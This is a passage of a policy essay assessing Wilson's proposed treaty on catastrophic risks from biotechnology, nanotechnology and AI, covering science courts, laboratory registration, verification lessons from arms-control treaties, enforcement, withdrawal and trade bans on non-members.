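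The European Union has much wider powers and can ban a chemical from sale in all 27 member countries. But its members share an elected parliament and a court whose rulings national judges apply, and they built these institutions over decades. For a worldwide treaty, a more realistic version of Wilson's plan would let the experts impose a ban that would lapse after a limited period, perhaps a year, unless the parties voted to keep it. The experts could then stop a dangerous experiment quickly, and governments would know that no industry could be closed permanently without their votes.

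### A court for harms that nobody can test

Wilson wanted a new kind of court because he thought existing ones would exclude warnings of catastrophe as untestable and not generally accepted by scientists. He took those two criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 US Supreme Court ruling that federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is admissible.

Wilson makes *Daubert* sound stricter than it is. The Supreme Court treated testing, peer review, error rates and general acceptance as factors for the judge to weigh, and rejected an older rule that required general acceptance. An expert can also test parts of a theory without causing the disaster. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail. A witness warning about an engineered virus could present evidence on how it spreads between ferrets, how often laboratory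 workers infect themselves and how well existing vaccines work. Wilson's objection is stronger for machines that do not exist yet, such as self-copying nanorobots, because there are no parts to test.

Wilson offered two remedies. First, the treaty would require each state to set up a "science court" that had to take account of minority scientific opinions, including untestable ones. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a science court in the 1960s, but his would have ruled on disputed facts and left decisions about values to politicians, while Wilson's would decide whether a project could continue. Second, citizens could take disputes directly to an international court.

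Under both proposals, the judges would preferably be lawyers who know enough science to question experts. Wilson cites a study suggesting that judges with scientific training are better at weighing conflicting evidence. If the body of experts selected an activity, its developer would have to show that it posed no unacceptable risk. Opponents of the collider would have had a much better chance under that rule, although their warning was poor.

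National science courts would be easier to create, but in the American collider case, a science court in Hawaii would still have lacked jurisdiction over a laboratory near Geneva. Courts in two countries could also reach opposite conclusions about the same virus, and researchers could move to the more permissive country.

An international court would avoid both problems, but Wilson's model for it is a strange choice. He wanted citizens to have access like that offered by the European Court of Human Rights, which refused to stop the collider. Applicants there must claim to be victims of a violation and must normally have tried their own country's courts first. A person worried about a future pandemic is not yet a victim, so Wilson's court would need a looser rule. If being at risk were enough to sue, anyone could challenge any project, and companies could use the court to delay competitors.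 The court could limit this by hearing only claims that describe a coherent route to disaster and answer the known evidence against it, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required.

### When the court and the regulator disagree

Wilson suggested that an international court could take over enforcement from the body of experts and use penalties and injunctions, which would prevent the two from punishing the same laboratory twice. The proposal leaves open what happens if the experts permit an experiment and a citizen asks the court to stop it. Judges who could reassess the risk would become a second regulator with less expertise, but without that power the citizen's right to sue would achieve little.

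Under the law of the sea, the Seabed Authority is the regulator, and a separate court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of an international tribunal in Hamburg, hears cases against it. According to Opinio Juris' *When the Regulator Becomes the Respondent* (2026), the chamber can decide whether the Authority broke its contracts or the law of the sea convention, exceeded its powers or misused them. Under Article 189 of the convention, the chamber cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion or replace the Authority's judgment with its own.

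A case in 2026 showed how difficult that line is to apply. Nauru Ocean Resources, a seabed exploration company, sued the Authority over an inquiry and asked the chamber for emergency measures, according to the 18 July order from ITLOS (2026), the chamber's parent tribunal. The Authority argued at the hearing that Article 189 put its discretionary decisions beyond review, according to the ITLOS transcript. According to the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), the chamber nevertheless found it plausible that the contractors had procedural rights, relying particularly on the Council's own instruction that the inquiry follow due process and be transparent and fair.

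Wilson's treaty could adopt this division, with the experts judging the risk and the court checking that they followed the rules. But a citizen who thought the experts had underestimated a danger could lose even if she was right. So the court should also be able to make the experts reconsider a decision and answer a serious minority warning in writing. This would give dissenting scientists the hearing Wilson wanted, without asking judges to settle arguments about physics or virology.

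### Public forums and comment periods

Besides including civil society members in the expert body, Wilson wanted a forum where the public could discuss which technologies to develop. Civil society organisations would choose its format, such as a conference or a series of town hall meetings, while helping to draft the treaty. A subsidiary body would run the events and compile the public's views, which the experts would have a legal duty to consider. The experts would also invite public comments before any major decision that was not urgent.

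Non-governmental groups could attend the parties' meetings as observers. Wilson models this on the convention on trade in endangered species, which admits qualified groups unless at least one-third of the parties present object. If 193 states were present, 65 would have to object, so a few hostile governments could not exclude a critic. The treaty would also require annual safety reports and a communications office to distribute information worldwide.

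The comment period is the most useful of these ideas because it lets outsiders point out mistakes before a rule takes effect. The forums are less convincing as a way to set an acceptable level of risk, since people who choose to attend a town hall meeting may not represent the rest of the public. Wilson also wanted the civil society members to "strongly advocate" the positions that emerged. He does not explain which position they should advocate if people in one country wanted inheritable genetic improvements and people in another thought them immoral.

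### Rules for scientists and their publications

Wilson would require scientists to train in the catastrophic risks of their own field and to follow a code of conduct obliging them to monitor themselves, their colleagues and their supervisors. The body of experts would set the standards, and national organisations modelled on US state bar associations would enforce them. The rules would apply to private as well as government-funded research, whereas the US biosecurity board involved in the H5N1 affair made its training recommendations only for federally funded institutions.

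Wilson says that state bar associations punish ethical violations and require all practising lawyers to join and to report one another. But in New York, for example, membership is voluntary, and the courts license and discipline lawyers. The system works because lawyers who lose their licence cannot practise. Biologists and programmers generally need no licence, and Wilson notes that amateurs can order custom DNA by post. It would be better to license dangerous work than a whole profession, so that anyone handling certain viruses would need a permit that regulators could withdraw. People with a duty to report a supervisor would also need protection against dismissal, which Wilson doesn't mention.

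He proposed a subsidiary body that would decide when the danger of publishing information outweighed the benefit. Scientists would have to remove sensitive details but could publish the rest. One of his examples is the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which US scientists had made public. In 2005 Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil condemned its release in the *New York Times* and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

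Redaction proved difficult with the H5N1 papers. The US board wanted to withhold the key details from the public but share them with scientists who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that this was not workable for the two papers, partly because nobody could quickly set up an international system for deciding who should have access. Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference, so other laboratories knew that the experiment was possible. Under Wilson's plan, the reviewing body would hold a collection of the most dangerous details in biology, making it a target for spies.

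Wilson's claim that the safeguards in that case were all voluntary is also not quite right, because the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. At least one state therefore already had legal power over publication. Redaction could still be useful for narrow details, such as the exact mutations in a virus. But the permit powers in Wilson's proposed treaty would work better, because regulators could review an experiment before it produced results that might need redacting.

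### Hughes's global regulatory regime

James Hughes had proposed something similar in 2007, including review and redaction of sensitive research before publication. Hughes wanted to strengthen the existing system of arms control and product regulation and extend it to emerging technologies, rather than create one new regulator. International agencies would monitor research themselves, and states that broke the rules would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

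Hughes paid more attention than Wilson to how industry might influence a regulator. His example was the Codex Alimentarius, which sets voluntary international standards for food. Its critics say it consults companies far more than public health advocates. Hughes thought trade unions and campaign groups could support regulators by monitoring research and raising the alarm, so he saw open, democratic societies as a precondition for effective control. That precondition is a problem for any worldwide treaty, because many of the states whose laboratories matter are not democracies.

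Hughes wanted governments to pay for protection as well as restrict research. Private firms have little reason to develop a vaccine against an attack that may never happen. The US government's Bioshield programme, which began in 2004, had offered billions of dollars for such products, but drug companies still doubted they would make enough money. Hughes proposed public funds for vaccines and safer designs, financed partly by a targeted tax on firms that profit from risky technologies. Wilson's experts would have no comparable budget. Adding one would improve his treaty, because a government that expected to receive vaccines would have more reason to accept limits on its laboratories.

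Hughes knew that readers would call this utopian. Albert Einstein had told the United Nations in 1947 that it needed a supranational authority to keep the peace, and none had been created. Hughes replied that experts had failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union and other political upheavals, and that humanity had "no other choice". Those failed forecasts show that political predictions are unreliable, including hopeful ones. Having no other choice is a reason to want a global regulator, but it does not make governments more likely to create one. Hughes thought it would take a worldwide movement strong enough to force reluctant states and companies to agree.

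## Verifying that states and laboratories comply

A regulator that bans an experiment still has to find out whether anyone is doing it. Arms controllers call this verification, and it includes the declarations, inspections and monitoring that parties use to check each other's compliance with a treaty. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed a widely quoted standard that verification is good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By this standard a few hidden missiles don't matter much, because they would not decide a war.

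Nitze's standard suits weapons that are large or need a lot of rare material. Satellites can count missile silos, and nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how much missing material should worry them. No such threshold exists for a contagious virus, because it multiplies and one vial could start a pandemic. A laboratory could also destroy its stock while inspectors waited to enter.

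Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is also hard to inspect because the treaty bans work according to its purpose, a rule that CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the general purpose criterion. An inspector cannot simply look for forbidden objects, since the same tank can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. Many of the relevant laboratories also belong to companies with trade secrets. Howard asked how inspectors could monitor commercial nanotechnology without damaging confidentiality, but did not have an answer.

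Inspectors need to establish that declared sites are doing only what their owners say and, which is much harder, that there are no undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. States responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gave nuclear inspectors wider access and let them test dust and soil for traces of hidden work.

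### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each party to declare its chemical weapons, its old weapons factories, and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declarations with what they find.

The convention sorts the chemicals into three lists. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes sarin, and only for permitted purposes such as medicine or protection. Phosgene is on the loosest list because factories use it to make plastics, and a plant must declare it only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year.

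The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, in which any party can demand that inspectors visit any place in another party's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government can hide unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, and can wait up to four and a half days after the inspectors land before letting them inside.

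No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, though several accused others of cheating. A government whose challenge found nothing would look foolish and might face a challenge in return, so one with good intelligence may prefer to keep it private.

Foresight Institute's *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?* quotes Mark Gubrud, an American physicist who wrote about nanotechnology and war, calling the chemical weapons verification system the most elaborate and intrusive in the history of arms control. Gubrud saw little reason to believe that a party could make or stockpile a "militarily meaningful" amount of chemical weapons without detection.

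The evidence since then is mixed. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But it had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, six months before someone used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames Russia for that attack and for the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies both.

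Such poisonings need only a tiny amount, so they do not contradict Gubrud's careful wording. Syria is a harder case for him. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin in 2017, killing more than 80 people. Inspectors had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration, so verification revealed a problem but did not prevent the attack. According to the FCDO, work to destroy the remains of the programme continues.

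Building on Gubrud's comparison, the Foresight Institute's post raised the possibility that classing nanotechnological weapons as a large kind of chemical weapon would be easier than writing a new treaty. Wallach later argued that some nanotechnological weapons already count as chemical weapons in law.

Even if the existing treaty covered nanoweapons, its routine inspections would not be useful, because they depend on lists of known chemicals and on quantities. A laboratory building a few microscopic devices would handle too little material to have to declare it, and a few might be enough if the devices could copy themselves. States would need new declaration rules based on equipment or types of experiment. Challenge inspections would be more useful, since they already apply to any location and do not depend on tonnage. That is a good reason to prefer the existing treaty for nanoweapons that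 act on the body, although the protection is limited because states do not use their right to request these inspections.

### How the biological protocol failed

The BWC had no such system, and its parties tried to add one. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. They thought no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the convention. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages.

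Tóth's text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and other relevant sites, such as laboratories handling the most dangerous germs. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated suspected violations at a party's request. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text, even with changes.

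According to Wilson, the Bush administration objected that the protocol would be ineffective, harm biodefence research and raise costs for the biotechnology industry. He reports that the Obama administration also opposed it, because states could easily feign legitimacy and because biotechnology was becoming harder to monitor.

The United States had evidence for the first objection. The Soviet Union had helped to write the BWC and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do so without attracting attention. The factory, which made only harmless bacteria, showed how little equipment a real one would need.

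The same project gave critics a reason to doubt American motives, because the United States had not mentioned it in the voluntary reports that BWC parties exchange. Inspectors visiting declared biodefence sites might have asked awkward questions about such work. The concern for secrecy was still legitimate, because research on defences shows where they are weak, and an inspector might pass on what he learned to his own government or to a rival company.

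Supporters of the protocol thought it would make cheating harder, since a government would have to file false declarations and keep its cover story consistent in front of specialists. They did not claim that it would catch every violation. Iraq's experience supports them up to a point. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had far wider powers there than any treaty would give them, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995. The inspectors made progress largely by studying import records, which showed that Iraq had bought many more tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed.

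The inspections took four years and were more intrusive than most governments would accept, but the inspectors eventually succeeded using ordinary paperwork. The United States was right that Tóth's text could not verify compliance in the strict sense, but that was a poor reason to end the talks, because the alternative was no checking at all. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties had to suspend their review conference for a year.

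A more serious objection is that weak inspections could give a cheater an official clean record. Drafters could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only what they saw at a named site, without certifying that the whole country complied.

### The working group in 2026

The parties did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments, laboratory cooperation and national laws.

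CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the BWC Working Group's December 2025 session ended without the final report it had hoped to adopt. The group met again in February and August 2026. On the second day of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chairman announced that delegations had agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft. But this agreement is provisional until the group adopts the whole document by consensus, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections.

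Even a successful report would not create any inspections. In February, CBW Events found a clear consensus that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, open to every party, on compliance and verification. Delegations disagreed about its task. Some objected to the wording "possible legally-binding measures", arguing that any effective verification system would have to be binding. The United States wanted the group to look only at Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted to include Article X, on peaceful exchange, so that verification would also check whether rich countries were sharing their technology.

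CBW Events reported that at the August session the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India asked for any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. The chairman warned that unless the 2027 conference could put some of the decisions into effect at once, they might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from a US non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, noted in September that five negotiating days remained. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office, schedules them for 7–11 December 2026. So 25 years after the United States rejected the protocol, states are deciding whether to begin discussing a replacement. This history is a warning to anyone drafting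 an emerging-technology treaty who plans to add verification later.

### Registering laboratories and tracing equipment

Wilson criticised the Biological Weapons Convention for having no verification body. He proposed that a body of experts set a threshold of danger above which laboratories would have to register internationally. These laboratories would also have to give notice when they carried out or planned certain activities, and open their records to international inspectors.

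Wilson modelled this proposal on a 2002 American bioterrorism law, which requires factories that handle food for the US market to register with the Food and Drug Administration, announce certain shipments and let officials examine their records. Foreign food companies must cooperate if they want to sell to Americans, because officials can stop their goods at the border. Wilson's treaty would lack this advantage, since a virus laboratory may have nothing to sell abroad.

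Laboratories doing research with possible harmful uses would also have to meet safety and security standards. The most dangerous engineered germs would have to stay in laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment, where staff work in sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. Wilson notes that Canada had just made this compulsory for laboratory-made H5 viruses. Fouchier had done the H5N1 experiments that prompted Wilson's article at an enhanced form of level 3, so the rule would have affected them.

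Wilson also adopted the Harvard biologist George Church's suggestion that DNA synthesisers, which build genetic material to order, should need a licence, carry an electronic tracking tag and have software that blocks dangerous sequences. The experts would review the list of dangerous sequences once or twice a year.

Tracing equipment is a good idea because it is easier to find a machine than to detect what someone intends to do with it. Drafters of AI treaties since 2023 have proposed something similar for the chips used to train AI systems. But Wilson himself reports that people could already buy synthesisers on eBay, so many machines would have been in use before the rule began. The locators would be most useful if manufacturers also recorded who bought the chemicals the machines use, because older machines would still need them.

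Blocking dangerous sequences is difficult. Companies that sell custom DNA already screen many orders voluntarily. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. A fixed list also misses dangerous sequences that nobody has recognised yet, and if the list were reviewed only once a year, a newly recognised sequence could be left off for months.

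### How a cap changes the odds

Wilson's last measure would limit each country to as many dangerous laboratories as its regulators could oversee. He did not calculate the effect, but simple arithmetic shows why the limit could help.

If one of 1,000 registered laboratories working with dangerous viruses is secretly breaking the rules, and international inspectors visit 50 at random each year, they have a 5 percent chance of visiting the violator in any given year. Over five years, with a new sample each year, the chance of at least one visit is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

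Inspectors may miss a violation during a visit, so the last column assumes that they recognise it only half the time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Registered laboratories | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of a visit in five years | Chance of discovery in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| 500 | 10% | 41% | 23% |
| 200 | 25% | 76% | 49% |

Cutting the number of laboratories from 1,000 to 200 raises the chance of discovering a violation about fourfold without hiring more inspectors. Hiring five times as many inspectors would raise it by the same amount, but capping the number of laboratories would also reduce the number of places from which a virus could escape.

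A cap on the number of laboratories would also reduce the number of false accusations for each violation found. Suppose inspectors make 50 random visits a year and wrongly suspect 2 percent of the innocent laboratories they visit, which produces about one false alarm a year. If one laboratory out of 1,000 were guilty, they would visit it about once every 20 years, so there would be about 20 false alarms for each real discovery, even if they always recognised the violation. With 200 laboratories there would be about four. This supports part of the American case against the protocol, since most accusations arising from random visits to a very large number of sites would be false.

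A 2023 survey led by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, so 50 visits a year could reach nearly all of them. BSL-3 laboratories would be harder to cover because there are far more of them. If Wilson's rule moved the most dangerous experiments to BSL-4, inspectors could concentrate on that smaller group.

A cap on the number of laboratories would be hard to negotiate. Wilson tied the limit to what each country's regulators could oversee, which would let rich countries keep many laboratories and leave poor countries with few or none. NTI reports that the BWC parties are still divided over access to biological materials and technology, and a cap would worsen that dispute. Shared regional laboratories might make the limit more acceptable if scientists from countries without their own could use them.

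### Finding work that nobody has declared

The arithmetic holds only if the guilty laboratory is on the register, because random visits to registered laboratories will never find an unregistered one. A cap could add to the problem if some of the 800 laboratories that lost their permits carried on in secret.

Wilson says very little about verifying compliance. Under his treaty, laboratories would register themselves, and inspectors would have no stated right to enter an unregistered site. The treaty would deal fairly well with careless scientists, but not with a government determined to deceive. That choice is partly defensible, because the accident that worried him most would probably happen in a laboratory with nothing to hide, such as Fouchier's. But Wilson also wanted to prevent the deliberate misuse of viruses, and there his treaty has the same gap he criticised in the BWC.

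Registration helps verification indirectly. If the law requires every laboratory of a certain kind to register, inspectors who find an unregistered one need to show only that it exists, not what it was for.

Howard's two draft treaties on nanotechnology handle concealment differently. Under Version A, the peaceful-uses treaty, governments would tell the United Nations, the public and other scientists about their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which would let them withhold a good deal. Other parties could visit any facility on a reciprocal basis after reasonable notice. Howard took the inspection clause from the Outer Space Treaty, where it applies to bases on the Moon. No such bases exist, whereas nanotechnology laboratories operate in universities and factories worldwide, and a government with few specialists could not inspect many of them. Howard acknowledged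 the difference in scale and suggested borrowing from the chemical convention and the draft biological protocol.

Under Version B, the total ban, the new organisation would run a worldwide verification system, although Howard left its technical details to an annex he did not write. Parties would have to report any suspected nanotechnology at once and accept challenge inspections, which Version A lacks. But the clause covers only sites "not already subject to national or international monitoring". Read literally, this would let a government protect a secret laboratory by monitoring it itself, so a drafter should delete the word "national".

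Bill Joy, who wanted to abandon the most dangerous technologies altogether, thought in 2000 that checking whether people had given them up would be difficult but not impossible, and that earlier work on the BWC would help. The system would have to resemble the one for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale and in fields that were more commercial than military. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also thought scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations, even at great personal cost.

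The BWC talks were still going on when Joy wrote, but governments refused to adopt the system he hoped to copy, even for that much narrower field. His point about scientists who speak out has held up much better than his optimism about that system. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. British and American experts who visited several Soviet sites in 1991 came away suspicious but without proof.

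Informers also make a secret laboratory easier to find. If it could be in any of 10,000 buildings, 50 random visits a year have a 0.5 percent chance of reaching it. If an informer narrows the search to 20 buildings, inspectors can visit all of them within the year. A treaty should therefore protect and perhaps pay people who report violations, and give inspectors a right, like the challenge inspection, to follow up on those reports. Without that right, a government could keep the inspectors out.

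### Checking software

Software is harder to inspect than a laboratory because so little of it is visible. Before 2015, the closest design for verifying software was *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann. It covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Inspecting an armed drone would show little about whether it complies, because one that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

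Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check each use of force instead. The weapon system would record what the human operator saw and the command they gave. A computer would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The state would keep the record secret but give the hash to an international treaty organisation. If someone later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the organisation could ask for the record, recalculate the hash and check that it matched.

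This method lets a government answer an accusation without publishing its military data in advance, which limits the secrecy problem that helped to defeat the biological protocol. However, a matching code proves only that nobody later changed the record, not that the record was true. A government could stage a false approval or leave an attack out of its records. The codes also could not show that a drone had no autonomous mode waiting for use in a war. The method would work best with a state that expected to keep the rules but might be tempted to alter its records of an embarrassing attack.

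States still have no treaty they could attach such measures to. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree that it would be legally binding.

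## Enforcing the treaty and dealing with states that stay outside

After an inspector finds a violation, someone still has to act on it. A treaty also has to deal with parties that withdraw and states that never join. A fine that works on a party may be useless against a state that never agreed to the treaty's penalties. Wilson proposed several ways to punish violators but said very little about how to treat states outside the treaty.

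### Penalties for breaking the rules

A laboratory that failed to meet the safety rules in Wilson's treaty would pay "substantial fines". Its government would be financially liable for any significant damage caused by its failure to regulate the laboratory properly. The body of experts could also punish violations that hurt nobody, and the proposed international court could issue injunctions.

Injunctions and penalties for violations that cause no harm suit catastrophic risks best, because they can work before anything escapes. Wilson criticized the liability protocol on modified organisms because liability applies only after the damage is done, but he does not explain why the same objection doesn't apply to his own version. He could answer that a government that expects to pay for an accident will take more care to prevent one, but this is true only of accidents it can afford. In the earlier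 example of a limit on deadly viruses, an escape that killed 10 million people cost $10 trillion, several times what the Dutch economy produces in a year. Once the possible damage exceeds what a government could pay, the prospect of a still larger disaster gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

Liability would also require proof of where an outbreak began. This is sometimes easy, as in Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which Wilson mentions. Only one known site held the strain, and a pipe there had a known leak. Wilson also writes that many scientists blame a Chinese laboratory for the swine flu outbreak of the late 2000s, but he seems to have confused it with the H1N1 flu epidemic of 1977. The 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, though nobody has yet established whose.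 Liability would work better if the register of laboratories also recorded which strains each one holds.

Treaties on nuclear accidents partly address the problem of damage too large for those responsible to pay for. They make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance up to a fixed amount. If virus laboratories had to carry similar insurance, they would pay annual premiums, which would be higher for careless laboratories. The insurance could not cover the damage from a pandemic, but the premiums would give managers a reason to fix safety problems such as leaking pipes.

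Some parties break a treaty because they cannot afford to keep it. In 1995 Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and made foreign aid for closing the factories depend on its progress, and Russia ended production in 2000. Wilson's proposed treaty includes fines for a country in that position but no money to help it comply.

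Fines would not deter a powerful government that broke the rules deliberately. Meselson (2001) notes in *The Problem of Biological Weapons* that the Biological Weapons Convention contains no sanctions. A party to the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response, so the procedure cannot punish them. Permanent members can also use the procedure for propaganda. In 2022 Russia filed a complaint accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

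### Leaving the treaty

Wilson's recommendations do not address withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave a treaty that lacks a withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give a year's notice. When North Korea tried to leave the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the Secretary-General replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed, and the UN still lists it as a party.

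Governments would be reluctant to join a treaty they could not leave, especially if a majority of members could change the rules and they might be outvoted. Weapons treaties usually allow withdrawal. A party to the BWC may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a very similar clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

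Three months' notice of withdrawal gives other members little time to respond to a state that has built up its expertise and equipment as a member. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, which is a better model. A drafter could add that a departing state must still answer for earlier violations, and that it must return any equipment or dangerous strains it received under the treaty to the supplier or keep them open to inspection.

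Because Wilson puts three technologies in one treaty, each withdrawal would do more harm. A state that left because it objected to a rule on AI would also take its virus laboratories off the international register. This is another reason to prefer separate protocols.

### Why states might not join

Wilson concluded that all states should agree to the treaty. He warned that otherwise researchers like Richard Seed would move abroad, "rogue states" could gain a monopoly over dangerous technologies, countries might race each other and neglect safety, and governments would fear putting their own industries at a disadvantage.

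These are good reasons to want every state to join, but some also give a government reason to refuse. If the rules bind only members, a government that fears rogue states and foreign competitors has a motive to wait until the others have joined. Wilson does not discuss what members should do about a state that keeps waiting. He had criticised the BWC because dangerous work could move to countries outside it, and the same objection applies to his treaty until every capable state has joined. He mentions that other countries had failed to end North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, but doesn't apply that lesson to his treaty.

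Abbott relied instead on "steering", which includes persuasion, incentives and peer pressure. Regulators from different countries would compare their methods under his framework agreement. International bodies would endorse industry codes that met agreed standards, in the hope that companies would compete to look responsible. He called countries with capable scientists but weak regulators "risk havens" and proposed giving them technical and financial help. One of his models was the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank regulators. Its guidelines on bank capital are not legally binding, but many countries follow them.

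He admitted that such networks work badly when their agencies have conflicting interests. Whether steering would be enough therefore depends on why a government regulates too little. A government that lacks skilled inspectors may only need help, but one that profits from lax rules faces what Abbott described as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to permit or restrict a risky kind of research. A country that permits it gains 3 units from the new industry, but each country loses 2 units from the danger of that research, because an accident would cross the border. If both permit the research, each gains 3 and loses 4. The last column adds a trade ban that a restricting country imposes on a permitting one. Under the ban, the permitting country loses 2 units and the restricting country loses 1.

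| A's choice | B's choice | Result for A and B without a trade ban | Result for A and B with a trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Restrict | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Restrict | Permit | −2 and 1 | −3 and −1 |
| Permit | Restrict | 1 and −2 | −1 and −3 |
| Permit | Permit | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |

Without the ban, A does better by permitting the research whatever B does. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B restricts it, and −1 instead of −2 if B permits it. B faces the same choice, so both permit the research and get −1 each, although each would get 0 if both restricted it.

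With the ban, A does better to restrict the research if B does, because permitting it would now leave A with −1 instead of 0. But if B permits the research, A still does better to permit it too. The ban can therefore sustain cooperation but not start it, so a treaty needs enough members at the outset. Suppose there are many countries, and each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.25 units. An outsider gains 1 unit by permitting the research, but loses 1.25 units (5 × 0.25) once five countries have joined, so it then does better to join. This leaves aside members' losses from enforcing the ban.

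The threat also has to be believable. If A permits the research anyway, B loses 3 by imposing the ban but only 2 by ignoring the offence, so B will be tempted to ignore it. A treaty can reduce this temptation by making the ban compulsory for members. It also helps if members gain something from the ban, such as protection for their own manufacturers.

Steering can also change the numbers. If shared findings persuaded A's government that its own laboratories endangered its people by 4 units instead of 2, it would restrict the research whatever B did. Something like this happened in 1969, when President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. Meselson explains that the programme was pioneering weapons that many other states could copy fairly easily, so it risked creating new threats to the United States with no compensating benefit. But according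 to former Soviet officials, Moscow believed the renunciation was a hoax and expanded its own programme.

Abbott's methods may therefore be enough when a technology mainly endangers the country developing it and that country's government recognizes the danger. They are much weaker when the country keeps the profits and most of the danger falls on others.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol used the kind of penalty in the example. From 1990 its parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. They later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the bans covered a large market from the beginning. A non-party could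 avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits, so members were punishing harmful production rather than the refusal to sign.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. *Lessons for COP30*, an article published by Earth.Org, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Its bans on trade with non-members were not the only reason countries joined. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, and China and India joined only after that. The Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, allows its members to trade with non-members, and non-members such as the United States still sell them genetically modified crops.

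Trade bans would suit some emerging technologies better than others. Nanomaterials in paint or sunscreen cross borders as goods, so members could refuse to buy them from a state outside the treaty. To restrict virus research in such a state, members could refuse to sell it DNA synthesisers and the chemicals for them, and exclude its scientists from joint projects. This would put real pressure on a small country but much less on the United States or China, which make much of this equipment themselves and whose trade few governments would give up.

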